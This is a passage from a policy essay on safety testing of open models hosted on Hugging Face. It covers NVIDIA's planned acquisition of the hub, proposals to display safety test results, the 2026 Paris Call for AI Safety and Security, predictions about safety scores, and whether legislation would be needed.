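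Enforcement has been incomplete even where the rule is clear. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy forbids.

NVIDIA is to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion under the deal of 3 September 2026. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and said NVIDIA could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. A year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from NVIDIA to protect its independence (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*).

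NVIDIA can afford to test far more models than Hugging Face could alone, but it also makes the chips that run most of these models and is the largest contributor of open models to the hub. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* argued that the hub would keep its developers if it stayed neutral about hardware. Safety tests would require neutrality about models too, since NVIDIA would be grading its competitors' models alongside its own. The heads of both companies also signed a letter this year urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them, as Fortune (2026) reported, so they are unlikely to adopt strict gatekeeping voluntarily.

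Hugging Face could do a lot to encourage safety testing without banning untested models. It could show on every model page whether anyone had reported a safety test, and leave a visible blank if nobody had. It could run a standard test on popular models and publish the models' answers along with their scores, and it could keep untested models off its trending list.

The cost of safety evaluations depends on how many models are tested. Suppose a short automatic test costs $5 per model. Testing all three million models would cost $15 million, but testing the 500 most downloaded would cost $2,500. Thorough tests by experts would cost far more. Casper and colleagues say that how to test thousands of models efficiently is an unsolved problem, partly because the models differ so much in design and new ones arrive constantly.

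There are several reasons to be wary of a stricter gatekeeper:

- Banned models move elsewhere. After payment processors put pressure on Civitai, the image-model site banned models of real people. Its users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported.
- Publishers may train a model to pass a known test without making it much safer.
- Small developers would find a compulsory test harder to pay for than Google or Meta would.
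- A single company would decide what millions of people can easily download. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face argued that open development "decentralizes power", while accepting that it leaves less control over risks.

These objections are strong against banning untested models, but much weaker against displaying results. An untested model would stay on the hub with a blank space on its page, and a small publisher would pay nothing. Publishers could still game the evaluations, but Hugging Face could reduce that risk by changing the questions regularly and keeping some of them secret.

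### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The signers promised to allow outside testing of advanced models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

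The United States and China did not sign the Paris declaration, and neither did Google or Meta, which publish the open-weight Gemma and Llama models. The signers acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

The agreement also fits open-weight models poorly. The ten companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but a developer cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. Their promises also do not bind people who modify and upload the companies' models.

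French President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models "where appropriate", according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). That wording leaves much of the decision to the companies. OpenAI had kept similar discretion in an earlier safety framework, which promised outside tests if the company thought them warranted and "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 25% on its commitment to have outsiders repeat its tests.

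That grade measures what OpenAI promised rather than what it did. The declining detail in developers' bias reports is closer to evidence of what companies do, although they may not have promised to continue those reports. The decline at least shows that a company can drop a voluntary practice after several years, whereas publishers who adopted Safetensors had little reason to go back to pickle.

### What to expect

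Capability scores will probably spread before safety scores. Publishers like to advertise what their models can do, and Hugging Face's display began with capability tests. In the *Evaluation Cards* collection, the developer was the only source for 15.1% of the model-benchmark pairs testing agents and 12.5% of those testing general ability, but only 0.8% of those testing safety. Outsiders produced nearly all the rest.

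Some evidence goes against this prediction. Most model cards for popular models already mention safety, and Reuel and colleagues found in 2025 that developers reported on offensive and other sensitive content more consistently than on any other subject, partly because such content can damage their reputation. The prediction is wrong if a count at the end of 2027 shows that at least as many of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face display a safety score there as display a capability score.

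Safety testing by the hub may also grow faster than testing by publishers, just as scanning spread faster than the conversion of old files. Hugging Face can test a public model without the publisher's consent, and it already has a computing service that runs evaluations. But a safety test, unlike a pickle scan, requires running the model, sometimes on several graphics cards. Hugging Face also has no agreed test to run, and for now it mostly displays scores that other people submit. Independent researchers may therefore remain the main source of safety results, with the hub displaying them. The first prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2028, publishers have supplied more of the safety scores on popular models than Hugging Face has.

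Some people will probably mistake a label for assurance that a model is safe, as they may already do with malware scans. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tells the public that Hugging Face users can see "safety results" before they download a model. The phrase refers to Protect AI's scans for malicious code, which do not test how a model behaves.

The word "verified" can lead to the same mistake, because a model could be verified in three different ways and still give instructions for making a weapon. Hugging Face puts the word beside a commit when the signature matches the publisher's key, and beside a test score when the test ran on the company's service. EvalEval, a research coalition that collects test results, shows a verified checkmark on its website when an organisation submitted its own numbers.

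Careful design might prevent some of this confusion. *Evaluation Cards* puts plain-language warnings beside each score and does not give models a grade or a pass. The 12 specialists its developers interviewed generally liked it, but they are not typical downloaders. An experiment could show one group a model page with a badge and another group the same page without it, then ask both whether the model was safe to use with customers. If the badge did not affect their answers, the worry would be misplaced.

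### Would only a law be enough?

One of the non-profit developers interviewed for the 2025 study thought better reporting would require legislation. The high signing rate on Maven Central, which requires signatures, supports this view. A legal duty to report would also help companies that publish poor results, which now stand out against competitors that publish nothing.

Existing laws cover only a small part of the hub. Chae and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations respectively. A common rule of thumb for the amount of calculation is

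6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data.

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion word fragments would take about 8.4 × 10²² calculations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Fine-tuning it on 10 million fragments would add about 4.2 × 10¹⁷, or one part in 24 million of that threshold. Laws of this kind can apply to the developer of a very large model, but usually won't apply to the person who removes its safeguards.

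Lawmakers could instead require large hubs to test popular models or display test results. That would cover modified models without anyone having to identify each publisher, although some publishers would move to hubs in other countries, much as Civitai's users moved to Hugging Face. Lawmakers would also have to specify the tests. One person interviewed in 2025 wanted governments to work with technical experts from outside the companies, so that the industry did not write its own rules. Until those experts agree on what makes a good test, publishers could meet a legal duty with the general warnings that many model cards already contain.
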